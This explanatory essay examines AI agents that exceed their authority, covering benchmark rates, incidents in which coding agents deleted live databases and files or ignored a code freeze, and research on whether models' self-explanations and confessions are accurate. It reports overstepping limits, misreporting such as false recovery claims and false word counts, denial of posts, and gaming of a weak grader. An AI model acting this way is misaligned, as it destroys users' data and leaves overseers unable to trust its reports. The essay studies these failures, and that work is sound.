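The runs covered all 24 combinations of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 97.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. This rate applies to their tasks but not to everyday use, because they started with cases in which an agent had already gone too far, and each task includes some pressure to do so again. In 118 of the 286 tasks, that pressure is a hostile text planted for the agent to find. The benchmark also measures how well agents infer what a user hasn't authorised, since the materials never state it, whereas Yue had told her agent explicitly.

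Other features of the test lower the figure. It counts only the actions on each task's list, and it stops a run after 35 turns or about five minutes. Runs that short would rarely include failures that occur because an agent loses track of a rule over a long session.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own models gives a much lower figure. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the company's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that models circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output, and an agent may produce dozens in one run. If each run had 35 completions, each with an independent 0.01% risk, the agent would get around a restriction in about 0.35% of runs. The monitoring covers a narrower kind of behaviour, counts only what it detects, and includes plenty of work in which no restriction comes up. The everyday rate for agents in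 general could be very different from both figures.

AuthorizationBench is more useful for comparing conditions. Two of the pressures it lists closely resemble two of the incidents. In one, there is so much material that an early detail about the limits gets lost, as probably happened with Yue's inbox. In the other, the permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, which is roughly what Claude faced on the restricted websites. Nothing on the list closely matches the disguised folders.

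In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures like these (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted hostile instructions (17.6%). They overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Longer reasoning didn't help overall either. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol improved with more reasoning, from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

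The agent overstepped in 1,209 (19.1%) of the 6,327 runs in which it completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate. A user who checks only whether the task was completed would miss all of these. Many would be easy to miss even on a closer look, because more than a third of the overstepping runs came from tasks in which the forbidden action did no direct harm.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. In 24.3% of the 720 pairings of a task with an agent, the agent overstepped at least once. If every run had carried the same independent 19.2% risk, the figure would have been about 47% (1 − 0.808³). The 30 tasks may have been somewhat easier than the rest, but their results on single runs were close to those of the full set. Overstepping is probably concentrated in particular pairings, because agents tend to repeat what they did on a task,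 whether they overstepped or stayed within bounds. Agents showed a similar split with the rules in coding projects, which they mostly followed either every time or never. A run of successes on one kind of task is therefore decent evidence about that task but poor evidence about a different one, even if the two seem as similar as handling a test inbox and a real one.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Zhang and colleagues caution that asking may not have caused the difference. Their user was also another language model, which answered every question with a clear preference, however many the agent asked. In 214 of the 313 runs in which the agent both asked the user something and overstepped, every question came after the first unauthorised action. An agent may therefore ask whether it can delete the old messages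 after it has already deleted some of them.

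## Asking an agent why it disobeyed

When an agent breaks a rule, users often ask it why. The reply is a self-explanation, a model's own account of why it did something. It arrives within seconds, is written in the first person, and is much easier to read than a log of commands. In three widely reported deletions by agents, the self-explanation became the best-known part of the story, and people quoted it as evidence of what the agent had been thinking.

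### Three deletions and three admissions

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a browser-based programming platform, deleted the software investor Jason Lemkin's live production database. Lemkin was among the users who complained that the agent ignored a "code freeze", an instruction to stop changing anything. He questioned the agent about the deletion and posted about the dispute on Twitter.

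The software engineer Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin repeatedly described the agent as lying and asked it to write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff. Goedecke infers that Lemkin had been pressing the agent on its mistakes until it admitted to making things up. This might be a fair way to establish that a human assistant had been dishonest, but a language model accused enough times is likely to admit to it whatever happened. The admission therefore cannot show whether the agent produced false statements because they looked like success or simply made a mistake.

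The agent also wrote that the deleted data could not be restored, which was false. Lemkin believed this claim about Replit's recovery feature even though he distrusted the agent's account of its own conduct. A remark in flyingpenguin's *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* suggests that he hadn't read the manual. The recovery claim was easier to check than the agent's account of its conduct, and it mattered more at that moment because a user who believes it may give up on data that still exists.

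Replit could act without knowing why the agent disobeyed. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced work on a planning and chat-only mode, "so you can strategize without risking your codebase". If ordinary software blocks all edits in that mode, the model can't break a code freeze, regardless of what it writes.

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the live data and the backups after finding an API token, a key that lets one program send commands to another, in an unrelated file. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the company recovered its data two days later.

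PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself and received what he called "a written confession enumerating the specific safety rules it had violated". The agent wrote, "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch", and added that it should have asked first. Journalists put the confession in their headlines, and Ticong's gives what appears to be a phrase from it as the cause.

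Crane checked part of the agent's account. In a post quoted in HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, he wrote that the rules the agent cited were consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. The rules were therefore probably in the agent's context, but this doesn't show whether or how they influenced the command the model produced. Crane also wrote that "Both safeguards failed simultaneously", but both were written instructions that could not block a command.

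The agent's motive is much less certain. It had been troubleshooting a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, and may have mistaken the live database for part of it. "I decided to do it on my own" would fit that mistake and disregard for the rules equally well. In either case, a token that worked only in the staging environment would have prevented the deletion.

The third admission came in November 2026. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law were gone. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent's reply in its headline: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Baude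 recovered the files from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions.

Nobody has published which Claude model Baude used or how it accessed his files. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) therefore leaves three causes open: the model misread the instruction, its file-handling tools had a bug, or its permissions were broader than Baude intended. The model's explanation, "carelessness", fits all three. Suppose that a misread instruction and a faulty tool are equally likely at first, and that the model would admit to carelessness 90% of the time in either case. The two causes are still equally likely after the admission, so it doesn't help the user choose a remedy.

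*claude deleted my file* (Rowe, 2026) describes how a user lost a file in March 2026 and found the cause by looking at his request. Rowe had asked Claude to export some slides as a PDF into the same folder as the source file. The folder already held a PDF with the same name, and the conversion script overwrote it. Rowe concluded that the prompt had been clear but that he hadn't thought carefully enough about what he was asking. That diagnosis suggests using a new filename for every export, a remedy that an explanation like "carelessness" would not have suggested.

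### What the model works from

When a user asks "Why did you ignore the freeze?", the agent's context usually still includes the commands it issued and their results, so the agent can often describe what it did quite accurately. If compaction has removed that record, or the user has opened a new chat, the model can still write an equally detailed answer. The user's question can also supply the missing information, as when the OpenClaw agent said it remembered a rule its user had just repeated.

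An agent's reasons are harder to recover than its actions because the product doesn't save a reason for each command. When the model processes the earlier text again, it repeats nearly the same internal calculations, so it may have access to some trace of what favoured the deletion. But the reply doesn't have to use that trace. Models learn to explain actions largely from text in which people explain their own, and a reply can sound convincing without matching the calculation that came before the action.

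Sampling adds a cause that the text doesn't record. Suppose the model gave an 80% probability to asking the user and 20% to the delete command just before the deletion, and the random draw picked the command. In four runs out of five, the same model with the same instructions would have asked. An accurate answer to "why" would have to include the draw. If the model answers "I was careless," it implies that more effort would have changed the result.

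An accusing question also determines much of the answer. Someone who asks "Why did you ignore the freeze?" assumes that the agent had the rule, broke it and could have done otherwise, and an agent that gives the natural reply accepts all of this. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tested how far ChatGPT would go along with such assumptions by asking it, in new conversations with no history, to explain why it had done things it had never done.

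In one, she told ChatGPT that it had urged her company to hire a giraffe as chief executive. It apologised and explained that it had paid too little attention to "executive competency, decision-making aptitude, or opposable thumbs". It also apologised for advising her to trade a cow for three beans and for releasing cloned dinosaurs in Central Park, and it listed steps it said it was already taking to deal with them.

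In case ChatGPT had recognised a joke and played along, Shane next tried an ordinary complaint, that it had told her to plant her radishes too late. ChatGPT apologised again, explained that it had given her generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future. The explanation was plausible, but ChatGPT had never given her that advice. Its promise would also have no effect in a new conversation.

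These few examples from one chatbot show that a model can give a specific, plausible reason based only on the question, but they don't show how often models accept a false accusation. Users can run a similar check on their own system by opening a new session with memory switched off and accusing it of something it hasn't done.

Models also deny things they have done. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told users that a screenshot of one of its posts was fake. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* reports that a screen recording showed the post was real. In one denial, Grok gave the reason "I don't respond in first person as Elon", but a claim about how it usually behaves is no substitute for looking up the post. Because models can make both false admissions and false denials, users can't judge self-explanations just by believing admissions and doubting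 denials.

Goedecke argues that getting a model to admit its mistake can do further harm. The model's earlier messages influence what it writes next, so a conversation full of mistakes and apologies makes it more likely to write like an incompetent assistant. He recommends correcting the error briefly and moving on, starting a new session, or editing the message that came before the mistake, if the product allows it.

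The mechanism is plausible, but Goedecke reports no measurements. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) observes that a chatbot often follows an admission of error with another error. This fits his argument, but it would also happen if the question were too hard for the model. The tests of rude and threatening prompts found little effect on accuracy, though they used single questions rather than long sessions full of errors. Even if Goedecke is wrong about the harm, the user loses little by following his advice, since an apology doesn't fix the task and may affect how far the user trusts the agent afterwards.

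### Self-criticism and judgement

A model's detailed account of its mistake can look like a sign that it now understands the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) compared how models criticised their errors with how accurate their original judgments were. Lee gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer: a male aged 17, a female aged 28 or a male aged 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, so a model that took formal writing as a sign of an older writer would go wrong.

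In three of the test's conditions, Lee revealed the correct labels after each attempt and asked the model what had led to its choices. A program then searched the 603 explanations for words such as "stereotype" and "stereotyping". The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the condition with no hints about where the answers had been written.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
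|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 14% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 60% |

DeepSeek V4 got fewer than a third of the matches right, which is worse than random guessing, and was the most confident model. Yet its explanations mentioned stereotypes three times as often as any other model's, and it began by thanking the user in 108 of 114 cases. Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses itself does not track how well it judges.

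That conclusion rests heavily on DeepSeek. Among the other five models, those that criticised themselves more also judged better: the three most accurate mentioned stereotypes in 14% to 19% of their explanations, and the two least accurate in 2% to 4%. Six models are too few to establish either pattern. The study also used only three texts, and its word search counted every use of the word, whether or not it was self-criticism. DeepSeek's results refute the assumption that a model which names its error fluently must be a good judge, but they don't show that self-criticism is generally worthless. The task also involved guessing ages, not following rules, and the study could not test whether a good diagnosis improves later answers because every session started afresh.

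Another way to test a self-explanation is to change something irrelevant and see whether the explanation changes too. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every submission with a new demand. With each action, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

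In half of the main runs, the models had a tool described as a way to reset their "internal processing state" when they noticed strain. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the other half, they had a tool that reported that all systems were running normally. No submission succeeded in any of the 200 runs, including the follow-up tests.

After using the supposed reset, the models lowered their strain ratings by an average of 1.17 points. A model might use any tool when its rating was at a peak, and the rating would then tend to fall anyway, so the reset was compared with a neutral tool. Three of the four models' ratings fell clearly more after the reset than after the neutral tool. Claude Opus 4.5's rating fell by 1.48 points after the reset and not at all after the neutral tool, and in one case it went from describing itself as "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic".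 GPT-5.1's ratings were low from the start and changed less.

Szeider then told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding and to treat any language about strain as cosmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings after the reset. Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a fair comparison.

Szeider compares the reset to a sugar pill, which can reduce a patient's pain through expectation. The description of the tool might likewise have changed something inside the model, and the model might then have reported that change correctly. Either way, the rating did not measure progress on the task, and there had been none.

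Szeider tested models' reports of their current state, not their reasons for breaking a rule, so the result applies to the three deletions only by analogy. The analogy is still close enough to concern users. If a line in a tool's description can change a model's account of itself, a question that mentions panic, laziness or deceit plausibly could too.

### Models trained to describe their own behaviour

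A model may still be able to describe itself accurately. Several research groups have treated this as a skill they can measure and train. They ask the model questions with checkable answers, such as whether changing a prompt would change its response.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) first run a model several times each on an original prompt and an edited one, then ask it to predict the result. To account for lucky guesses, they compare each model with a simple rule that uses only the model's overall tendencies. If edits change a model's answer in just 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time without any knowledge of the particular case. A model earns a positive score only if it predicts better than this rule.

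Current models score above zero but well short of perfect at predicting their own behavior, and the stronger ones are not always better. On one simple mathematics problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading extra statement would not change their answers. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten runs and Gemini's in all ten. On a programming task, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its solution would call at least one of a list of common built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did. In its reasoning, it had mentioned the method that the other four used, but treated it as rare.

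Zeng and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures. They also trained three families of open models on thousands of such questions, rewarding correct predictions. The models improved overall, including on some kinds of question they had not been trained on. The researchers doubt that the models gained special insight into their own workings, since general knowledge of how language models behave could explain much of the improvement. Accurate predictions are useful to users either way, but they give no reason to believe the model over an outside observer who has watched it for long enough.

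Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence in *Introspective Coupling* that an explanation can draw on the process it describes. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one task, they put a hint such as "Hint: A" in a multiple-choice question and recorded whether removing it changed the model's answer. They trained the model to state what would happen without the hint, and added a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour close to the original.

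Training still changed the behaviour slightly, so some of the explanations the model had learned from were out of date. If the model had merely memorised them, it would have repeated the outdated ones. Where the old explanation and the new behaviour disagreed, the trained model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases. It did so in 82% of cases in a task about moral judgements and 63% in one about refusing requests. Without the penalty, the effect disappeared.

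Guo and colleagues also copied internal values from the model's processing of one question into its processing of another. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation by a similar amount. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the explanation came to depend on some of the same calculations.

So it is too strong to say that every language model only makes up its explanations. But the result covers only narrow questions about one known influence, in a model trained to answer them. An agent that deletes a database has not been trained to explain why it did so, and nobody has told it which of the several thousand words in its context to consider.

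### Confessions rewarded for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to report any failure to follow instructions. After the model answers a user, a system message asks for a second output, the confession. The confession must list every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and note anything ambiguous or uncertain.

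The main answer and the confession receive separate rewards. The main answer can be rewarded for being correct, helpful, safe and well written, among other things. These aims can conflict, so a model may learn to make a poor answer look good. Another model scores the confession only on honesty, by checking whether the list is complete and the assessment accurate. The confession doesn't affect the main answer's reward, so a model that cheated on the task loses no reward by reporting it and gains reward if the report is accurate.

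One of OpenAI's examples resembles an ordinary summary that breaks its word limit. A user asked for a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. In the version OpenAI published, the first two sentences have 11 and 19 words. In its confession, the model wrote that the letter had met the request about its subject but not the one about sentence length, although the printed numbers would have led a reader to believe the lengths were correct.

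There are four possible outcomes:

| | Confession reports a violation | Confession reports compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The answer broke an instruction | True positive | False negative |
| The answer complied | False positive | True negative |

Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, false negatives, in which the model broke an instruction and did not confess, made up 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If the model broke an instruction in half of the cases, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations (0.044 ÷ 0.5). If it broke one in a fifth of them, it failed to confess 22%.

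False positives matter too once violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a model breaks an instruction in 2% of its answers, confesses to 90% of those violations and wrongly confesses after 3% of its compliant answers. The share of confessions that are true is then

0.02 × 0.9 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.38

More than half of the confessions would be false alarms. They could still be useful, because a person could find most of the violations by checking only about 5% of the answers. But a user who treated each confession as proof would often correct something that wasn't wrong.

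In another test, OpenAI trained a model with a weak grader that the model could fool, and used the same grader for the confessions. The main answers got worse while appearing to improve, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the grader. The company calls this a key assumption, and it may hold less well as models get better at inventing such stories.

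Most of the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions would therefore probably catch a deliberate shortcut more reliably than an error like the disguised folders, where the script appeared to follow the rule. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

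The method doesn't show that the apologies Lemkin, Crane and Baude received were reliable. An ordinary apology is part of the main conversation, where the model's training rewards many things besides honesty, and it often follows an accusation. The model writes a confession in response to a standard request, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and covers the instructions it followed as well as those it broke, with checkable evidence for each.

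### What, which rule and why

A confession reports mainly on which instructions the model broke. Users who ask an agent "why did you do that?" often want to know this too, along with what the agent did and what caused it. PocketOS's agent covered all three matters in a few sentences, and a reader needs different evidence for each:

| Statement in the PocketOS account | Question it answers | What can check it |
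|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a database volume | What did you do? | The log of commands and the hosting company's records |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | What did you do? | The text of the conversation |
| It broke a rule against destructive actions without permission | Which rule did you break? | The rules as written, and whether they were in the context at the time |
| It was trying to "fix" a credential mismatch | Why? | The log can show that an error came first, but not that it led to the deletion |
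| It "decided" to act on its own | Why? | Nothing in the log |

Logs can show what an agent did, and a model can be very useful in reading them. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis after Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Given the log, Claude picked out the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which deletes the listed folders and everything in them, including the user's entire home folder (`~/`). Anyone who opens the log can confirm that the command is there, but not Claude's claim that the agent included `~/` "accidentally".

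Logs are only partly enough to establish which rule the agent broke. They show the action, and the rules file or system prompt shows the rule's wording, but someone has to judge whether the action falls under the rule. In Dhuri's tests, the agent that applied one rule most strictly was breaking another. And if compaction dropped a rule, an agent that later lists its violations may be comparing its actions with a rule it did not have when it acted.

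For the third question, a log can rule out some explanations. If the agent never opened the file it blames for a misunderstanding, its explanation is wrong. But a log can't show which of the remaining explanations is right. The model's visible reasoning sometimes helps, as it did when the model had decided to approximate the sentence lengths in the letter. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they are better able to control what their visible reasoning shows when asked to.

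Repeating the task under changed conditions gives better evidence of a cause. Crane's team could set up a copy of the system with no real data and run the same task 20 times with the stray token in place and 20 times without it. Suppose the agent deleted the copy in six of the runs with the token and none of the runs without it. If the token made no difference, all six deletions would fall in the runs with the token only about 1% of the time. That result would identify the token as a cause, so PocketOS would know to remove it, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent had been guessing, careless or determined to help.

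## Experiments on seeing the model as a person or a machine

Researchers can study people, as well as agents, by repeating a task with one thing changed. They can show people the same answer, mistake or disaster, describe the system behind it in different ways, and record what people predict the system will do and how much they trust or blame it.

### Guessing what else a system can do

Users can try a system on only a few tasks before deciding what to use it for, so they have to generalise from those. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people do this the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f). It represents a person's belief that system f will answer question x correctly after they have seen its answer to a different question, x′.

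Their example compares two systems that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also solve multivariable calculus problems but not single-variable ones, which students learn first. A user who works out that the first system can only do arithmetic will use it for nothing else and get no wrong answers. A user who sees the second system solve a multivariable problem will probably assume that it can solve single-variable problems too. If that user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of the answers will be wrong. The second system is at least as good as the first on every question, but it produces worse results because the user has made an inference that would have been sound about a person.

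To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements from people recruited online. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw a model's answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 standard test sets. For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict many of them. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a changed estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

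People who saw a correct answer to one puzzle became more confident about a nearly identical one, but such inferences could easily be wrong. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match in one of these puzzles and then failed the other.

The researchers then scored how well people's expectations fitted eight models. For each question the score was

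yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the person's confidence that the answer will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets how much more a mistake matters than a success. At α = 1, users would rely on the model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. At α = 99, they would want to be 99% sure. GPT-4 came first of the eight at α = 1, with an average score of 0.569. At α = 99 it came last, with 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that where mistakes are costly, a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it.

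That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. At α = 99, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the scores imply that people's confidence in those answers averaged a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The researchers also divided each score by the total weight, so making fewer mistakes doesn't in itself improve GPT-4's score. The confidence figures at this stage came from BERT's estimates, not from people who had seen GPT-4's answers. A safer reading is that as the models improved, people got no better at telling in advance which questions the models would get wrong.

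The eight models tested are now old, and the most capable of them, GPT-4, dates from 2023. Current models seldom fail at simple sums after solving an economics problem, as Llama-2 did in another of the paper's examples. But users still make the same kind of inference about harder work. Summer Yue did so when she gave an agent access to her real inbox after it had behaved well on her test inbox.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested a more specific version of the idea, that people judge an AI by what humans find easy or hard. If so, they would take failure at an easy task, or success at a hard one, as strong evidence of the system's overall ability. In the laboratory experiments, this habit distorted people's beliefs in predictable ways and could lead them to adopt or reject a system wrongly. For example, someone who reasons this way would think a model that miscounts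 the words in a paragraph is hopeless, though it may be excellent at summarising the paragraph.

### Predicting a model's choices from one's own

Many instructions leave something to the system's judgement, so the user has to predict what it will choose. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, studied such predictions with problems from economics. In January 2025 they asked 300 Americans to make choices about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, such as how many of 100 tokens, worth real money, to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a busy user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

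In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also leaned towards their own answers, so those who would give away more tokens tended to expect the chatbot to give away more. He and colleagues describe a person's prediction as

ρa + (1 − ρ)m + rB

where a is the person's own choice, m is the average human choice and B is the gap between the model's choice and that average. A person who predicts perfectly has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose that a user would give away 10 tokens, people on average give 30 and the model gives 50, so B is 20. With ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.25, the user predicts 4 + 18 + 5 = 27 tokens. When the model gives away 50, the user may well feel that it ignored their wishes, although they never stated any.

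He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of systems like GPT-4o predicted its choices more accurately. In September 2025 they asked another 300 people to predict other people's choices instead. These participants relied on their own tastes about as much but predicted substantially more accurately. Imagining oneself in the other's place is a reasonable way to predict a stranger's choices, but it worked poorly for GPT-4o.

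The researchers also show, in theory, how a better model could leave such a user worse off. Suppose the loss from a choice is the square of its distance from the best one, and a user's usual default has an average loss of 100. A model that is always off by 21 would have a loss of 441. A user who perceives only half of its bias expects a loss of about 110, so they sensibly keep to the default. If an update reduces the error to 19, the true loss is still 361, but the user expects about 90 and starts delegating whenever looking into the details would be too much trouble. Nobody has observed this in practice, and the experiment did not let people delegate anything.

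GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and He and colleagues expect that newer models may come closer to what people predict. They think people's habit of leaning towards their own choice when predicting the model's will last longer. If two users with opposite tastes each expect the same model to share theirs, at least one of them must be wrong, however good the model is.

### Machine, tool or companion

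People's views of language models come partly from how others describe them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with three videos, each under five minutes long. The machine video explained how a model produces text, the tool video explained which tasks it is good for, and the companion video presented it as a possible social partner with intentions of its own. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

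In November 2024, 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. People who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for thinking and remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for feelings and free will (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily states such as tiredness. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so its viewers also rated language models higher on capacities it had not mentioned.

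The machine and tool videos did not lower these ratings compared with no video, but they made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. Confidence averaged 5.39 after the tool video, 5.15 after the machine video and 4.70 with no video. Nobody tested whether viewers had become better at it. Viewers of the tool video also trusted the outputs more (4.77) than viewers of the companion video did (4.31), so calling a model a tool does not by itself make people cautious.

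To see whether the videos affected behaviour, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 604 people in August 2025. Participants answered eight obscure yes-or-no or either-or questions after reading answers from "Theta", a fictional system whose replies the researchers generated with GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, separately, half contradicted themselves. For example, one reply said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities had banned all diving there.

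The companion video again raised people's ratings of the model's mind, but the videos made almost no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

| Video | Agreed with Theta overall |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The machine video did make people more responsive to contradictions in Theta's answers. Across all groups, agreement fell from 85% for consistent answers to 62% for contradictory ones. Among people who had seen the machine video, it fell from 87% to 57%. Knowing how a model produces text may have prompted them to read the reasoning more critically. The tool video rejected the person-like view just as firmly but didn't have this effect, which suggests that explaining the mechanism helped, rather than using the word "machine".

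Even these more careful readers had no way to spot an answer that was wrong but consistent. Participants agreed with Theta slightly more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment measured only what people did minutes after a single video, and it showed them far more contradictions than they would normally meet. People who had seen the companion or tool video rated the model's thinking lower if they had first answered the questions using Theta, so a few poor answers may correct an inflated view as well as a video can.

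### Trust after a mistake

Research on older machines suggests that people who see a model as a program lose trust in it easily. In experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people tie their pay to forecasts from either an algorithm or a person. People who had watched the algorithm make its forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

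A sharp loss of trust is fairly reasonable for someone who expects a machine to be almost perfect. Suppose that a user is 90% sure that a program errs once in 100 tasks and thinks there is a 10% chance that it errs once in five. After one error on the first task, the chance that it is the unreliable kind rises to

0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.69

If the user had instead expected the good kind to make a mistake once in ten tasks, the same mistake would raise the chance only to 18%. The user misjudges the model more because of their starting belief than because of how they react to the mistake.

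Trust in human-like agents appears to last longer. De Visser and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an animated character or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust declined less when the adviser was more human-like. When the advisers also tried to repair trust as a person would, the differences between them largely disappeared. But because the advice was getting worse, people who kept trusting it were not better calibrated. Dzindolet and colleagues saw a similar problem when they told students why an automated aid might make mistakes, which restored trust even when it was unwarranted.

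None of these experiments used a language model, and people's comments on today's chatbots do not suggest that they expect perfection. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked people to react to a chatbot that invented an academic reference. About a fifth accepted that such systems have limits, another fifth said their trust would depend on how it did in future, and 18% said they would no longer trust it. Users who already know that chatbots make things up start with lower expectations, so an error disappoints them less.

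Dreyfuss and Raux's results also offer a different explanation for sudden loss of trust. A user may give up on a chatbot that fails at simple counting because they expect machines to count perfectly, or because a person who couldn't count would be no use for anything harder. Researchers could test which explanation is right with an error on a problem that few people could solve. It should damage trust if users expect a perfect machine, but do little harm if they are judging the chatbot as a person.

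### Three ways to apologise

Chatbots usually apologise after a mistake, and the wording can encourage users to see the chatbot as a person or as a machine. Ashktorab and colleagues compared three kinds of apology by showing 162 participants conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gave a booking in the wrong time zone. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry" and the correct time. The explanatory one added that the chatbot hadn't accounted for the time difference, and the empathic one added that the mix-up might have caused inconvenience. Participants saw two apologies at a time and picked the one they preferred.

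Overall, people liked explanatory apologies best and rote ones least, but the order depended on the mistake. When the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, apparently because she was a woman, people preferred the empathic apology. Some thought that blaming the training data sounded like an excuse. When it had invented a reference, the differences between the three kinds of apology were too small to establish any preference.

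These results show which apologies people prefer. Ashktorab and colleagues did not test whether any apology helped people judge the chatbot's next answer. In every conversation, the chatbot fixed its mistake at once and Alice was satisfied. The researchers wrote the explanations to fit the mistakes, but a chatbot's own explanation can be false, as when ChatGPT explained radish advice it had never given. Half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation, so users could easily mistake the kind of apology they like best for a diagnosis of the error.

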